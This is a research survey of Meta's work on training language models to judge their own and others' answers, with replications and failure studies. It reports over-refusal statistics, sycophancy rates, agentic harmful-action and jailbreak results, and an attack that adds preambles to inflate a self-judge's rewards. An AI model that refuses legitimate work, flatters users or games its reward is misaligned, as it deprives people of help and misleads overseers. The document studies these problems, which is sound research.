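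Muse Spark did worse on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its rate on Meta's internal test was 62.9%, compared with 47.6% for GPT-5.4 and 51.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both people and model judges can favour agreeable answers, so the score isn't evidence of which kind of feedback Meta used.

Meta AI, the assistant that runs on Muse Spark, was much more cautious than the model itself because it has additional safeguards. Muse Spark alone refused 11.0% of legitimate cybersecurity questions in chat, while Meta AI refused 30.3% in its fastest mode and 17.6% in its thinking mode. Meta acknowledges that the additional safeguards may be too aggressive. Much of Meta AI's over-refusal therefore came from safeguards that Meta could change without retraining the model.

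### Later Muse models and their judges

Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) compares it with the first version:

| Measure (lower is better) | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sycophancy, internal test | 57.9% | 49.2% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts (OR-Bench) | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| Successful jailbreaks (StrongREJECT v2) | 25.2% | 0.5% |
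| Harmful actions (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7% | 1.1% |

The model refused fewer harmless prompts, and fewer attacks succeeded, so it didn't become safer simply by refusing more. The scores can't show how much of the improvement came from human labels, written principles or other training.

Models did much of the judging in these tests. Meta used Petri, a system in which one model plays a user who tries to provoke bad behaviour from the tested model, and another model grades the conversation. In one set of tests, Meta had two judges grade Muse Spark 1.1 against its behavioural principles. The stricter judge found a violation in 19.5% of the scenarios. That figure reflects the worst of six attempts under sustained pressure, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. The two judges mostly agreed, but both were models, and people might have reached different verdicts.

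Meta also tested the first Muse Spark using user feedback that, unlike Llama 2's comparisons, did not require anyone to choose between two answers. It looked for real conversations in which an earlier assistant had misunderstood an ambiguous request and the user had corrected it. Meta treated each correction as evidence of what the user had wanted, and had a model turn it into yes-or-no criteria for grading new answers. Muse Spark met 71.2% of these criteria on average.

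Meta released a larger flagship, Muse Wonder, in October 2026. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes the model's progress to pretraining and reinforcement learning, including training on long and varied coding tasks. Meta compared the most capable version with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in post-training and on tasks it hadn't. That version did better on the untargeted tasks than its scores on the targeted ones would have predicted, which Meta credits to the stronger base model. Meta released a smaller model for routine agent work on November 9, according to its *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026).

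Muse Spark 1.1 assessed its own training data in a review, which is the closest these products have publicly come to self-judging. Meta gave the model samples of its SFT examples and of its reinforcement learning answers, along with the rewards those answers had received. The model rated how concerning each example was and whether it would endorse being trained on it, and added comments. Other copies of the model combined the reviews into one report.

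It endorsed most of the SFT examples but criticised some for confident claims that nobody could verify. It had more reservations about the rewards, and flagged cases where a careful answer seemed to have scored lower than a more fluent or compliant one. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had used the model's assessments of its own judgments directly in training. At Meta Superintelligence Labs, developers weighed the reviews against other evidence before deciding what to change.

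## Later work at Meta on training models to judge, 2024 to 2026

In the self-rewarding and meta-rewarding loops, only the model itself checked its judgments. From April 2024, the same research group increasingly used tasks where the correct verdict was known in advance, first for mathematics and then for training models to judge.

### Known answers in place of a judge

Self-rewarding had done little for mathematics, and five of the seven researchers behind it returned to the problem with one new colleague in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). They started with Llama 2-Chat 70B and about 7,500 school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark's training set, each with a human-written solution. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the known one. The researchers paired correct solutions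 with incorrect ones, trained the model on the pairs, and repeated the process for four rounds.

They also changed the DPO loss, because it can fall even as the correct solution becomes less probable. Halving the chosen answer's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth gives exactly the same loss as doubling the first and halving the second. Pang and colleagues saw this happen on GSM8K, where the probability of correct solutions fell during ordinary DPO training. They added a second term:

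$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $y_w$ is the correct solution, including its reasoning, $|y_w|$ is its length, and $\alpha$ is a weight, which they set to 1. The new term is the ordinary SFT loss on the correct solution, so the total loss rises if that solution becomes less probable. The Llama 3 team adopted this stabilising term.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
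|---|---:|
| None (Llama 2-Chat 70B) | 55.6% |
| SFT on the human solutions | 63.5% |
| Ordinary DPO, one round | 61.8% |
| DPO with the added term, round 1 | 73.1% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% |

Two rounds of self-rewarding had slightly lowered accuracy on the same benchmark. The comparison favours the newer method, which used training problems of the same kind as the test, but it suggests that the base model could learn much more mathematics than it had from training on its own judgments.

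The gains still shrank to half a point by the fourth round. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the number of training pairs fell from about 20,000 to 5,000 over three rounds because the model no longer gave any wrong answers to many of the questions. The check also doesn't cover the reasoning. On a question with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, and training then treats the reasoning before a correct guess as good. The method needs an answer key, which most chatbot requests don't have.

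### A judge trained on deliberately mismatched answers

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, found a way to make an answer key for judging. Their procedure, published in August 2024, creates pairs in which one answer should be worse by design:

1. Take a human-written prompt from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
2. Have a language model answer it.
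3. Have that model change the prompt into a related but different one, and write a good answer to the new prompt.
4. Have the judge compare the two answers as replies to the original prompt, 15 times.
5. Keep one judgment that picks the first answer, with its reasoning. If there is none, discard the pair.
6. Fine-tune Llama 3 70B Instruct on the judgments kept, and use the result as the judge in the next round.

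For instance, if the original prompt asks how to keep a basil plant alive indoors, the altered one might ask how to dry basil. An answer to the altered prompt can be fluent, detailed and well organised, but it is no use to someone whose plant is dying. A judge that looks only at style will often choose wrongly. Asking the model directly for a bad answer produced a judge that scored about three points lower.

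The meta-judge's bias toward high scores had reinforced itself because nothing corrected it. In this method, the label comes from how the researchers made the pair of answers, so a judge can't change it by giving higher scores. The label can still be wrong if the first answer is poor or the altered prompt is too close to the original.

Wang and colleagues tested the judge on RewardBench, about 3,000 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over five rounds. When they trained the same model on human labels from HelpSteer2 instead, it reached 87.0%. A conventional reward model that NVIDIA had trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, so a fairly small set of human labels could match the synthetic method.

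Most of the improvement was on difficult chat questions (58.9% to 84.2%) and safety (69.2% to 91.5%), while accuracy on ordinary chat fell by a point. Agreement with human ratings rose from 65.5% to 71.0% on the HelpSteer2 validation set, but only from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench, where it had reached 79.0% after the first round.

No one labelled comparisons for this training, but people had written all 20,582 prompts, and Meta had already trained Llama 3 Instruct on human preferences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting model that is "already reasonably aligned" to human preferences.

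### Private thoughts, judged by their results

*Thinking LLMs*, published in October 2024 by researchers at Meta FAIR, Berkeley and New York University, describes training Llama 3 8B Instruct to write out private thoughts before answering any kind of request, including requests for poems or marketing copy. The researchers had no human-written thoughts for the model to imitate and no judge that could assess thoughts, so they used a judge that never read them.

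They therefore had the model write eight outputs per prompt, each with thoughts and an answer, and showed the judge only the answers. The outputs with the best and worst answers, including their thoughts, formed a DPO pair, so training made thoughts that led to good answers more likely.

To control length, the researchers subtracted a penalty from each answer's score. The penalty was the answer's length multiplied by a setting, $\rho$, of up to 0.5. They measured both score and length in standard deviations from the average of the eight answers. With $\rho = 0.5$, an answer that scores one standard deviation above average but is two standard deviations longer than average gets $1 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0$, which counts as average.

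Asking the model to write thoughts before answering initially lowered its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.9% to 17.3%. With training, the rate rose to 52.5%, compared with 48.4% for a model that had the same training but answered directly. The thoughts therefore added about four points, while repeated training against the judge added over 23. The four-point gap depends on comparing each model's best round, because the thinking model peaked in round 3 and fell to 50.8% in round 4, when the direct-answer model was still improving.

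The judge in the best run was ArmoRM, a separate reward model. The researchers also tried the Self-Taught Evaluator, with prompts that Llama 2-Chat had written for the self-rewarding project:

| Judge used in training | Best win rate, direct answers | Best win rate, with thoughts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Self-Taught Evaluator (70B) | 43.6% | 47.6% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 48.1% | 51.1% |

Meta-rewarding, with the same starting model and prompts from the same source, had reached only 39.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the two projects controlled length differently, but the model seems to have learned more from a good outside judge than from its own judgments. In the meta-rewarding experiments, using the Starling reward model had made the model worse. That now looks more like a problem with Starling than with outside reward models in general.

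Accuracy on math problems fell again. The original model solved 69.7% of GSM8K problems when told to give only the final number. After training with the Self-Taught Evaluator as the judge, the direct-answer model solved 51.3%, and the thinking models scored even lower. Only 2.2% of the training prompts were mathematical.

### Judging as a task with a right answer

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, January 2025) introduced EvalPlanner, a judge that writes its own rubric. It reads the prompt and plans how to assess answers before reading any. It then applies the plan to two answers and gives a verdict. For a request to extract two facts from a text, one plan was to check that the answer contained both facts, stated them correctly, and included nothing else.

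EvalPlanner was trained on about 22,000 response pairs, with no human comparisons. Most were WildChat pairs made by the Self-Taught Evaluators method, and the rest paired right and wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model wrote five plans for judging each pair and applied each plan eight times. Two rounds of DPO used the judgments with the right verdict as chosen examples and the others as rejected ones. EvalPlanner therefore also learned from failed judgments, whereas the Self-Taught Evaluator had learned only from successful ones.

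EvalPlanner scored 93.9% on RewardBench, up from 84.0% for the Llama 3.1 70B model it started from. In a smaller experiment, the model scored 86.8% when it planned freely and 83.9% when the researchers restricted it to a list of criteria. EvalPlanner depends less on the wording of one fixed rubric than the original self-rewarding experiments, which depended on it heavily.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, May 2025) used the same data but replaced DPO with an online reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several judgments of the same pair. Each judgment earns 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

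This is a verifiable reward, even when the quality of a response is a matter of taste. If the researchers made one of two condolence messages by answering a different request, a program can check whether the judge picked the other one, even though it can't check which message is kinder.

In one version, the researchers also rewarded consistency by giving the judge a point only if it chose the right answer in both orders. On one test, this reduced the share of verdicts that depended on answer order from 36.8% to 28.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Another version scored one answer at a time, as the self-rewarding judge had, so order couldn't affect it. It was rewarded for giving the better answer in a pair the higher score. It gave both answers the same score in 9.4% of pairs.

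J1's main test was Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. One contains about 10,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other contains answers to questions that have a correct solution:

| Judge | Training comparisons | Human preference | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, no judge training | None | 65.9% | 65.7% | 65.8% |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 22,000 synthetic | 65.6% | 70.2% | 67.9% |
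| J1 70B | 22,000 synthetic | 66.3% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| ArmoRM 8B (reward model) | 1,000,000 | 60.6% | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM 27B (reward model) | 237,000 | 68.3% | 66.7% | 67.5% |

J1 beat DeepSeek's reward model overall, though it was trained on less than a tenth as many comparisons. Whitehouse and colleagues present their synthetic data as a way to avoid the human-annotated pairs that most earlier work, including DeepSeek's, relied on. But J1's advantage is entirely in correctness. Its training added 7.2 points on correctness and only 0.4 on human preference, a gain within the margin of error. DeepSeek's model has fewer than half as many parameters as J1 but agreed with people more often.

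The synthetic pairs probably explain this. A judge trained on them learns to detect answers that are wrong or off topic, but the pairs contain little information about which of two correct, relevant answers a person would prefer. Llama 2's annotators faced that choice in the many pairs they marked as near-ties.

Whitehouse and colleagues also report that J1 outperforms DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, on tasks without a checkable answer. This is true of the difficult chat and safety questions in RewardBench, but R1 does better on PPE's human votes, scoring 68.0%.

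A judge's benchmark score also does not reliably predict how useful it will be in training. ArmoRM has the lowest overall score in the table, yet training with it produced the best model in *Thinking LLMs*. Saha and colleagues left using EvalPlanner as a reward model to future work.

*J1* has seven authors. Whitehouse worked in GenAI, the product group, and the other six worked in FAIR. GenAI therefore had some part in this research, but that doesn't show that Meta used J1 to train a released model.

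### Safety returns to the loop

The self-rewarding and meta-rewarding researchers had not included safety in the reward. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) based the reward entirely on safety, and counted false refusals as failures along with unsafe responses. The paper came from Meta Superintelligence Labs and Johns Hopkins University in October 2025, and Jason Weston was again a co-author.

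Their method, WaltzRL, trains two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The conversation model answers the user. The feedback model labels the answer as unsafe, needlessly refusing or satisfactory, and writes advice. If the label is anything other than satisfactory, the conversation model uses the advice to revise its answer. In one case, a user asked about legitimate ways to disguise a source of income, and the conversation model refused. The feedback model suggested blind trusts as a safe topic, and the revised answer explained them.

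In WaltzRL, the conversation model gets a reward of 1 for an answer that is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. Under Llama 2's combined reward, by contrast, a blunt refusal could score as well as a careful answer whenever the prompt had a safety tag. The feedback model's main reward is the change in the conversation model's reward, so it gets 1 for advice that turns a refusal into a good answer and −1 for advice that spoils a good answer. This reward counts only if the feedback model also labelled the original answer correctly.

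| System | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Unsafe answers, average of three tests | False refusals, OR-Bench | False refusals, average of two tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.0% | 26.5% | 45.3% | 25.7% |
| The same with Llama Guard 4 | 16.0% | 9.0% | 48.7% | 29.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, one model | 13.2% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 8.6% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 7.6% |

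Llama Guard made the system safer but increased false refusals, because it can only block an answer. Reinforcement learning with a single model achieved most of the reduction in false refusals. The second model mainly improved safety, cutting the average rate of unsafe answers from 12.2% to 3.7%. It intervened on only 6.7% of ordinary AlpacaEval prompts.

WildGuard, a safety classifier, labelled all the answers for this training, with no human labellers. It also scored the tests, so the models may have learned its particular errors, a problem that the first Cringe experiments had as well. The training prompts came from the same collections as the WildJailbreak and OR-Bench tests. A third collection, FORTRESS, supplied no training prompts. Unsafe answers fell just as sharply on FORTRESS, from 40.4% to 6.2%, but false refusals, already rare, fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%.

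A count of refusals is also weak evidence of whether an answer is useful. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked for the advantages of playing down environmental conservation. The model first refused, then gave a balanced overview of opinions on conservation. Zhang and colleagues present this revised answer as a success, but it still avoids the question, though more politely than the refusal did.

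### From self-improvement to "co-improvement"

In December 2025 Weston, a co-author of both the self-rewarding and meta-rewarding papers, argued against taking people out of AI research. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) call the goal of autonomous self-improving AI "misguided" because, they argue, it is neither the fastest nor the safest way to superintelligence. They propose building AI that does research with people, including choosing problems, designing benchmarks, running experiments and writing the values a model should follow.

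They argue that people and AI working together would make faster progress, because AI was not yet mature enough to improve itself unaided and people and models are good at different things. That argument weakens as models do more research on their own. They also argue that working together would be safer, because people who take part at every step can steer the work, while an autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal. This depends on people still being able to follow the research. The paper is a position paper and has no experiments testing either claim.

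Weston and Foerster list self-rewarding models as one kind of self-improvement, with two unsolved problems: aligning the model's values and checking that its judgments of itself are reliable. They describe LLM judges and synthetic data as standard components of leading models, and they don't propose a return to large-scale human comparisons. They want researchers, rather than annotators, to stay involved, and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself.

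Weston is the only author of the self-rewarding paper who also signed this one, so its views can't be attributed to the rest of the group. A month later, he and three of the others worked on a project that gave model judges a larger role. In that project, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used a strong, already trained model during the pretraining of a new one, to rewrite the training text and to judge what the new model wrote. They report strong gains in quality, safety, factual accuracy and reasoning. Because the judge is a separate model, any human preferences it learned in its own training can pass to the new model without more human labelling.

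*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes the same approach to pretraining and adds a step closer to the original self-rewarding idea. After the model answers, it writes a critique and a verdict on its own text, which is meant to improve its reasoning and its judgment of itself.

The group therefore still aims to do much of its training without human labels, but Weston, at least, now wants people involved in the research. The term "co-improvement" was still in use in October 2026, when *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper on co-improvement between people and AI agents, cited Weston and Foerster on its first page.

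## Independent tests of models that train on their own judgments

Researchers at several universities and at Microsoft have rerun the self-rewarding loop on newer and mostly smaller models. One or two rounds often helped. With more rounds, some models kept improving slowly, some stalled and some got much worse. Most of these researchers were comparing the original loop with their own fix for it, so they had more reason to tune the fix than the original.

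The baseline in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* is close to the original method. It starts with Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 5,000 example answers and 1,871 judgments, with explanations by GPT-4o, and then runs four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ran three rounds on two versions of Mistral 7B. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) used small versions of Llama 3 and Llama 2 and measured accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions. Its baseline ranks answers by DPO's implicit reward, the ratio between the current model's probability for an answer and the reference model's. When a prompted judge ranked the answers instead, accuracy fell from the first round.

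| Baseline from | Model | Self-scored rounds | Measure | Before | Best round | Last round |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Temporal Self-Rewarding* | Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 8.7% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 3 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 10.7% | 12.6% | 10.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 3 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.0% |
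| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 | 5 | Accuracy, five question sets | 80.2% | 81.0% | 68.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 | 2 | Accuracy, five question sets | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |

Model size mattered in the *Temporal* experiments, where Llama 3.1 70B's win rate rose from 20.0% to 35.6% at its best, while Llama 3.2 3B's rose only from 3.0% to 3.4%. But the same researchers doubled Mistral 7B's win rate, from 12.7% to 25.5%, while Zhou and colleagues saw almost no improvement in a Mistral model of the same size. The two teams used different example answers, judging examples and benchmark judges, so success seems to depend on such details as well as on the model.

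The plain loop beat two alternatives on Llama 3.1 8B. Repeated SFT on the model's own top-scored answers peaked at 9.6%, which is consistent with the Llama 3 team's failure to improve its largest model by training it on its own coding answers. SPIN, which treats the dataset's answers as chosen and the model's as rejected, peaked at 8.9%.

### Noisy labels between near-equal answers

Self-rewarding training often requires labeling one answer "chosen" and another "rejected" even when both are good. Llama 2's annotators could mark such a pair "negligibly better/unsure", but DPO treats every pair as a definite preference. Wang and colleagues argue that the resulting errors accumulate because each model learns from its predecessor's labels and then labels the next batch.

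Independent researchers measured how often successive models agreed when ranking the same five answers. In the plain self-rewarding loop, M1 and M2 put 39% of pairs in the same order, and M2 and M3 did so for 46%, compared with the 50% expected from random rankings.

CREAM uses this agreement to soften the labels. The current model and its predecessor both rank the answers, and $C$ is the share of pairs they put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The loss mixes each pair with its reverse:

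$$L = C\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

Five answers make ten pairs, so if the two models agree on eight of them, $C$ is 0.8. Training then pushes the model towards an 80% preference for the chosen answer instead of near-certainty. If $C$ is 0.5, it pushes the model towards no preference.

With CREAM, Llama 3's accuracy peaked at 83.7% in the third round and was still 82.7% after the fifth. With the plain loop, it had fallen to 68.6% by then. Llama 2 gained much less from CREAM, reaching 50.5% after two rounds. It reached 59.4% with the help of an outside reward model and the benchmarks' answer labels. CREAM relies on agreement between successive models, so it can't correct an error that both make.

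In CREAM's first round, the weight on the original labels, $C$, averaged 0.39, so the reversed labels carried the other 61%. Accuracy still rose from 80.2% to 81.7%, while the plain loop, which used only the original labels, reached 81.0%. Since accuracy rose whether the original or the reversed labels had more weight, the order of the labels probably explains little of the first-round gain.

### Two rewards inside one model

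After DPO, researchers can get a ranking from the same model in two ways, by having it score answers in words or by computing its implicit reward. If the loop works as intended, the two rankings should mostly agree.

Zhou and colleagues found that the model's verdicts as a judge disagreed with its implicit reward on 50%, 50% and 52% of new pairs over Mistral 7B's three rounds, about the rate expected by chance. The two also disagreed on 48% to 50% of the pairs the model had just trained on. The implicit reward largely reproduces those pairs' labels, which came from the previous judge, so the updated judge would have reversed about half of its predecessor's verdicts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the newer judge may have been better, but its accuracy on RewardBench, excluding ties, was only about 50% for Mistral 7B and 60% for the Instruct version.

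The proposed fix trains only on pairs where the two rewards agree, and adds a loss that pulls the rewards towards each other. It also averages four versions of the judging prompt and penalises length in later rounds. With these changes, Mistral 7B reached 24.9% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 10.7% for the plain loop and 15.9% with an outside reward model, Skywork-Reward. The Instruct version reached 35.0%, against 24.0% for the plain loop.

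No single component explains the improvement. Removing any one of them from Mistral 7B's last round lowered the score by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The agreement filter selected more accurate labels on RewardBench, though two rewards from the same weights can still be wrong in the same way.

### Chosen and rejected answers that grow alike

In the original experiments, a smaller share of prompts yielded a usable pair of answers in the second round than in the first. *Temporal* found that the surviving pairs deteriorate too. Over four rounds, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

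The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the weights, shows why this matters:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the gap in implicit reward between the two answers. Each $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. When the two answers are nearly identical, so are the directions, and subtracting one from the other leaves little training signal.

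*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* proves that this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the answers' representations. The constant can vary from pair to pair, so the proof doesn't establish that training must stop. The plain loop's win rate was still rising in the fourth round, from 17.5% to 19.9%.

Most of the benefit of the researchers' repair came from taking the rejected answers from the initial model. That change alone raised the length-controlled win rate to 25.7%, and taking the chosen answers from a next-generation model as well raised it to 27.9%. The repair produces fewer near-equal pairs, whereas Wang and colleagues' method relies less on them. But when a later model's answers are paired with an earlier model's, the model being trained may also learn differences in style that have little to do with quality.

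### Length and a model's own style

Mistral 7B Instruct shows how length can make a stalled loop look successful:

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average length in characters | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 16.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |

The model's uncorrected rate rose 12.3 points, improving in every round, but its corrected rate rose only half a point and peaked after one round. Yuan and colleagues published only uncorrected rates, so their steady gains could show a similar pattern if corrected.

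A model that judges its own answers may also favour its own phrasing, whatever the length. The evidence on this is indirect. *Temporal* replaced Llama 3.1 8B's scores with those of AutoJ, a separate judging model. The 13-billion-parameter version of AutoJ clearly improved the results, while the 6-billion-parameter version left them about the same. If self-preference were the main problem, the smaller version should also have helped, unless it was too weak in other ways. The judge's ability therefore seems to matter more than whether it is a separate model.

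### A theoretical guarantee and its limits

In January 2026, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved guarantees for a simplified loop. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Scoring answers by the model's own log-probability is the purest form of self-preference. Yuan and colleagues instead used a prompted judge, which compares an answer with a rubric and can give a low score to a very probable answer. Log-probability falls with each added token, so it tends to favour short answers, whereas the prompted judges favoured long ones. DPO's implicit reward differs from both because it measures probability relative to a reference model.

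The proof assumes that:

- the set of models that training can reach includes the best solution to the training objective;
- the model gives its most likely answer a probability of at least $c$, for every prompt and in every round;
- that answer always leads the runner-up by a margin of at least $\gamma$ in log-probability.

With $n$ training examples per round and $T$ rounds, and with a suitable setting for the KL penalty, the result is:

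$$P\big[\pi_T(y^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The left side is the chance that the final model assigns a probability of at most $1-\delta$ to $y^*$, its own most likely answer. The symbol $\lesssim$ means the inequality holds up to constants and logarithmic factors. On the right, $A$ does not depend on the number of rounds, and $B_T$ is the part that depends on the starting model. The quantity $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of that model's top answer, so it is 2 if $p$ is always 50% and 100 if $p$ is always 1%.

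The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data roughly halves it. The influence of $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, by about 70% with each extra round if $n$ is 10,000 and $c$ is 0.01. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can fail often when $\kappa_0$ is large compared with $n$, and conclude that repeated rounds let a model overcome a poor start.

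Their definitions weaken that conclusion. Because the minimum $c$ also covers the starting model, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The term containing $\kappa_0$ is therefore at most $1/\sqrt{c}$ even after one round, and further rounds can at most halve the bound.

For long answers, $c$ is also tiny. If a model never gives any token a probability above 90%, every 200-token answer has a probability below one in a billion. It would then take billions of examples for the bound to rule anything out.

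The guarantee also concerns confidence rather than correctness, so a model can improve by the theorem's measure while growing more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right one 40%. With this reward and $\beta = 1$ in the exact solution from which DPO is derived, each round squares the two probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The wrong answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

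### How the loop breaks

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed study of failure in this kind of training, *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for three rounds on safety, general knowledge or reasoning questions. Each model judged its own answers positive or negative, and GPT-5 served as the reference. "Answer quality" is the share of answers GPT-5 accepted, and "self-reward fidelity" is how often the model's verdicts matched GPT-5's.

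On ordinary safety prompts, three of the models improved, including Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 89.9% to 92.2%, and Qwen2.5 7B, which rose from 86.6% to 90.1%. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4% without any tampering.

Zhu and colleagues then attacked the loop by changing only the prompts. One attack selects questions on which the model's verdicts differ most from GPT-5's. The other adds a short preamble to each question, written by a second model trained to raise the self-judge's score without changing GPT-5's verdict. Llama 3.1 8B fell to 74.5% with the selected questions and 71.3% with the preambles. When trained with CREAM, it fell less, to 80.2% and 83.4%. Versions of both attacks that didn't use GPT-5 were weaker.

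To find out how reliable the judge has to be, the researchers flipped some of Llama 3.1 8B's correct verdicts in the first round. They then continued training in two ways, either letting the judge change with the model as usual or keeping the original model as a frozen judge:

| Verdicts matching GPT-5 in round 1 | Change in quality over three rounds, changing judge | Part of that change after round 1 | Change after round 1 with a frozen judge |
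|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80.6% | +0.3 points | −1.6 | About 0 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 points | −7.2 | About 0 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points | −48.8 | −6.0 |

With its verdicts unchanged, the model started at 84.8% agreement and gained 2.3 points. Llama 3.2 3B collapsed on ordinary prompts, probably because its own judge started at 71.8% agreement and the model needed more than roughly 77% to improve.

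The frozen judge is the control that the original self-rewarding experiments lacked. In this experiment, bad labels did some harm with either judge, but letting the judge change did great damage and caused most of the continuing decline. On ordinary prompts, where the labels were good, Llama 3.1 8B reached 92.2% with a changing judge and 91.5% with a frozen one.

The fidelity scores suggest that the judge may fail by approving almost every answer. A judge that approved every answer would be right exactly as often as the answers were good, so its fidelity would equal the quality score. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, finishing with 45.4% quality and 44.4% fidelity on ordinary prompts, and with 32.1% and 31.9% after the preamble attack. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that a collapsing model loses its ability to tell good answers from bad.

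Their remedy limits how far training on answers can alter the judge. Before each round, they take 16 fixed question-and-answer pairs and compute which directions of change in the weights would alter the model's verdicts on them. During training, they remove part of each update $g$ along those directions:

$$\hat g = g - \alpha\,QQ^{\top} g$$

The columns of $Q$ span the sensitive directions, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. An update with four units along those directions and three outside them is reduced to two units along them and still has three outside. The procedure lengthened a round by 2.4%.

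| Llama 3.1 8B, answer quality after three rounds | Ordinary prompts | Selected questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Changing judge | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| Changing judge with the remedy | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| Frozen judge | 91.5% | 87.7% |

Freezing the judge is simpler and worked better here under attack, but the projection did better on Qwen2.5 7B, with 81.7% against 79.4%. These are single runs. The projection also raised Llama 3.2 3B's result on ordinary prompts from 45.4% to 84.4%, which is still below its original result.

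The method removes changes to the judge without distinguishing good ones from bad. In ordinary training, 45% of what it removed, measured by squared size, would have improved the judge and 40% would have harmed it. Under attack, 76% was harmful. The method also worked less well on subjects outside the 16 example pairs. When those pairs were about safety, quality under attack rose by 10.7 points on safety but by only about three on general knowledge and reasoning.

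### Questions with correct answers

Better chat scores often came without better accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' repair more than doubled Mistral 7B's AlpacaEval score, but its GSM8K accuracy barely changed, going from 36.6% to 36.5%. They attribute this to a low learning rate and to training prompts unlike the test. In the *Temporal* experiments, Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K accuracy rose from 53.0% to 55.0% after four plain rounds, and the model solved three more of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. In Wang and colleagues' longer run, Llama 3's GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.4% to 59.3%.

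*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* tries to fix this by judging one step of a solution at a time. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step. The solution then continues from the chosen step. If all six tie, the model goes back a step. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

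The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math, averaging accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model and method | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7B, judging whole answers | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
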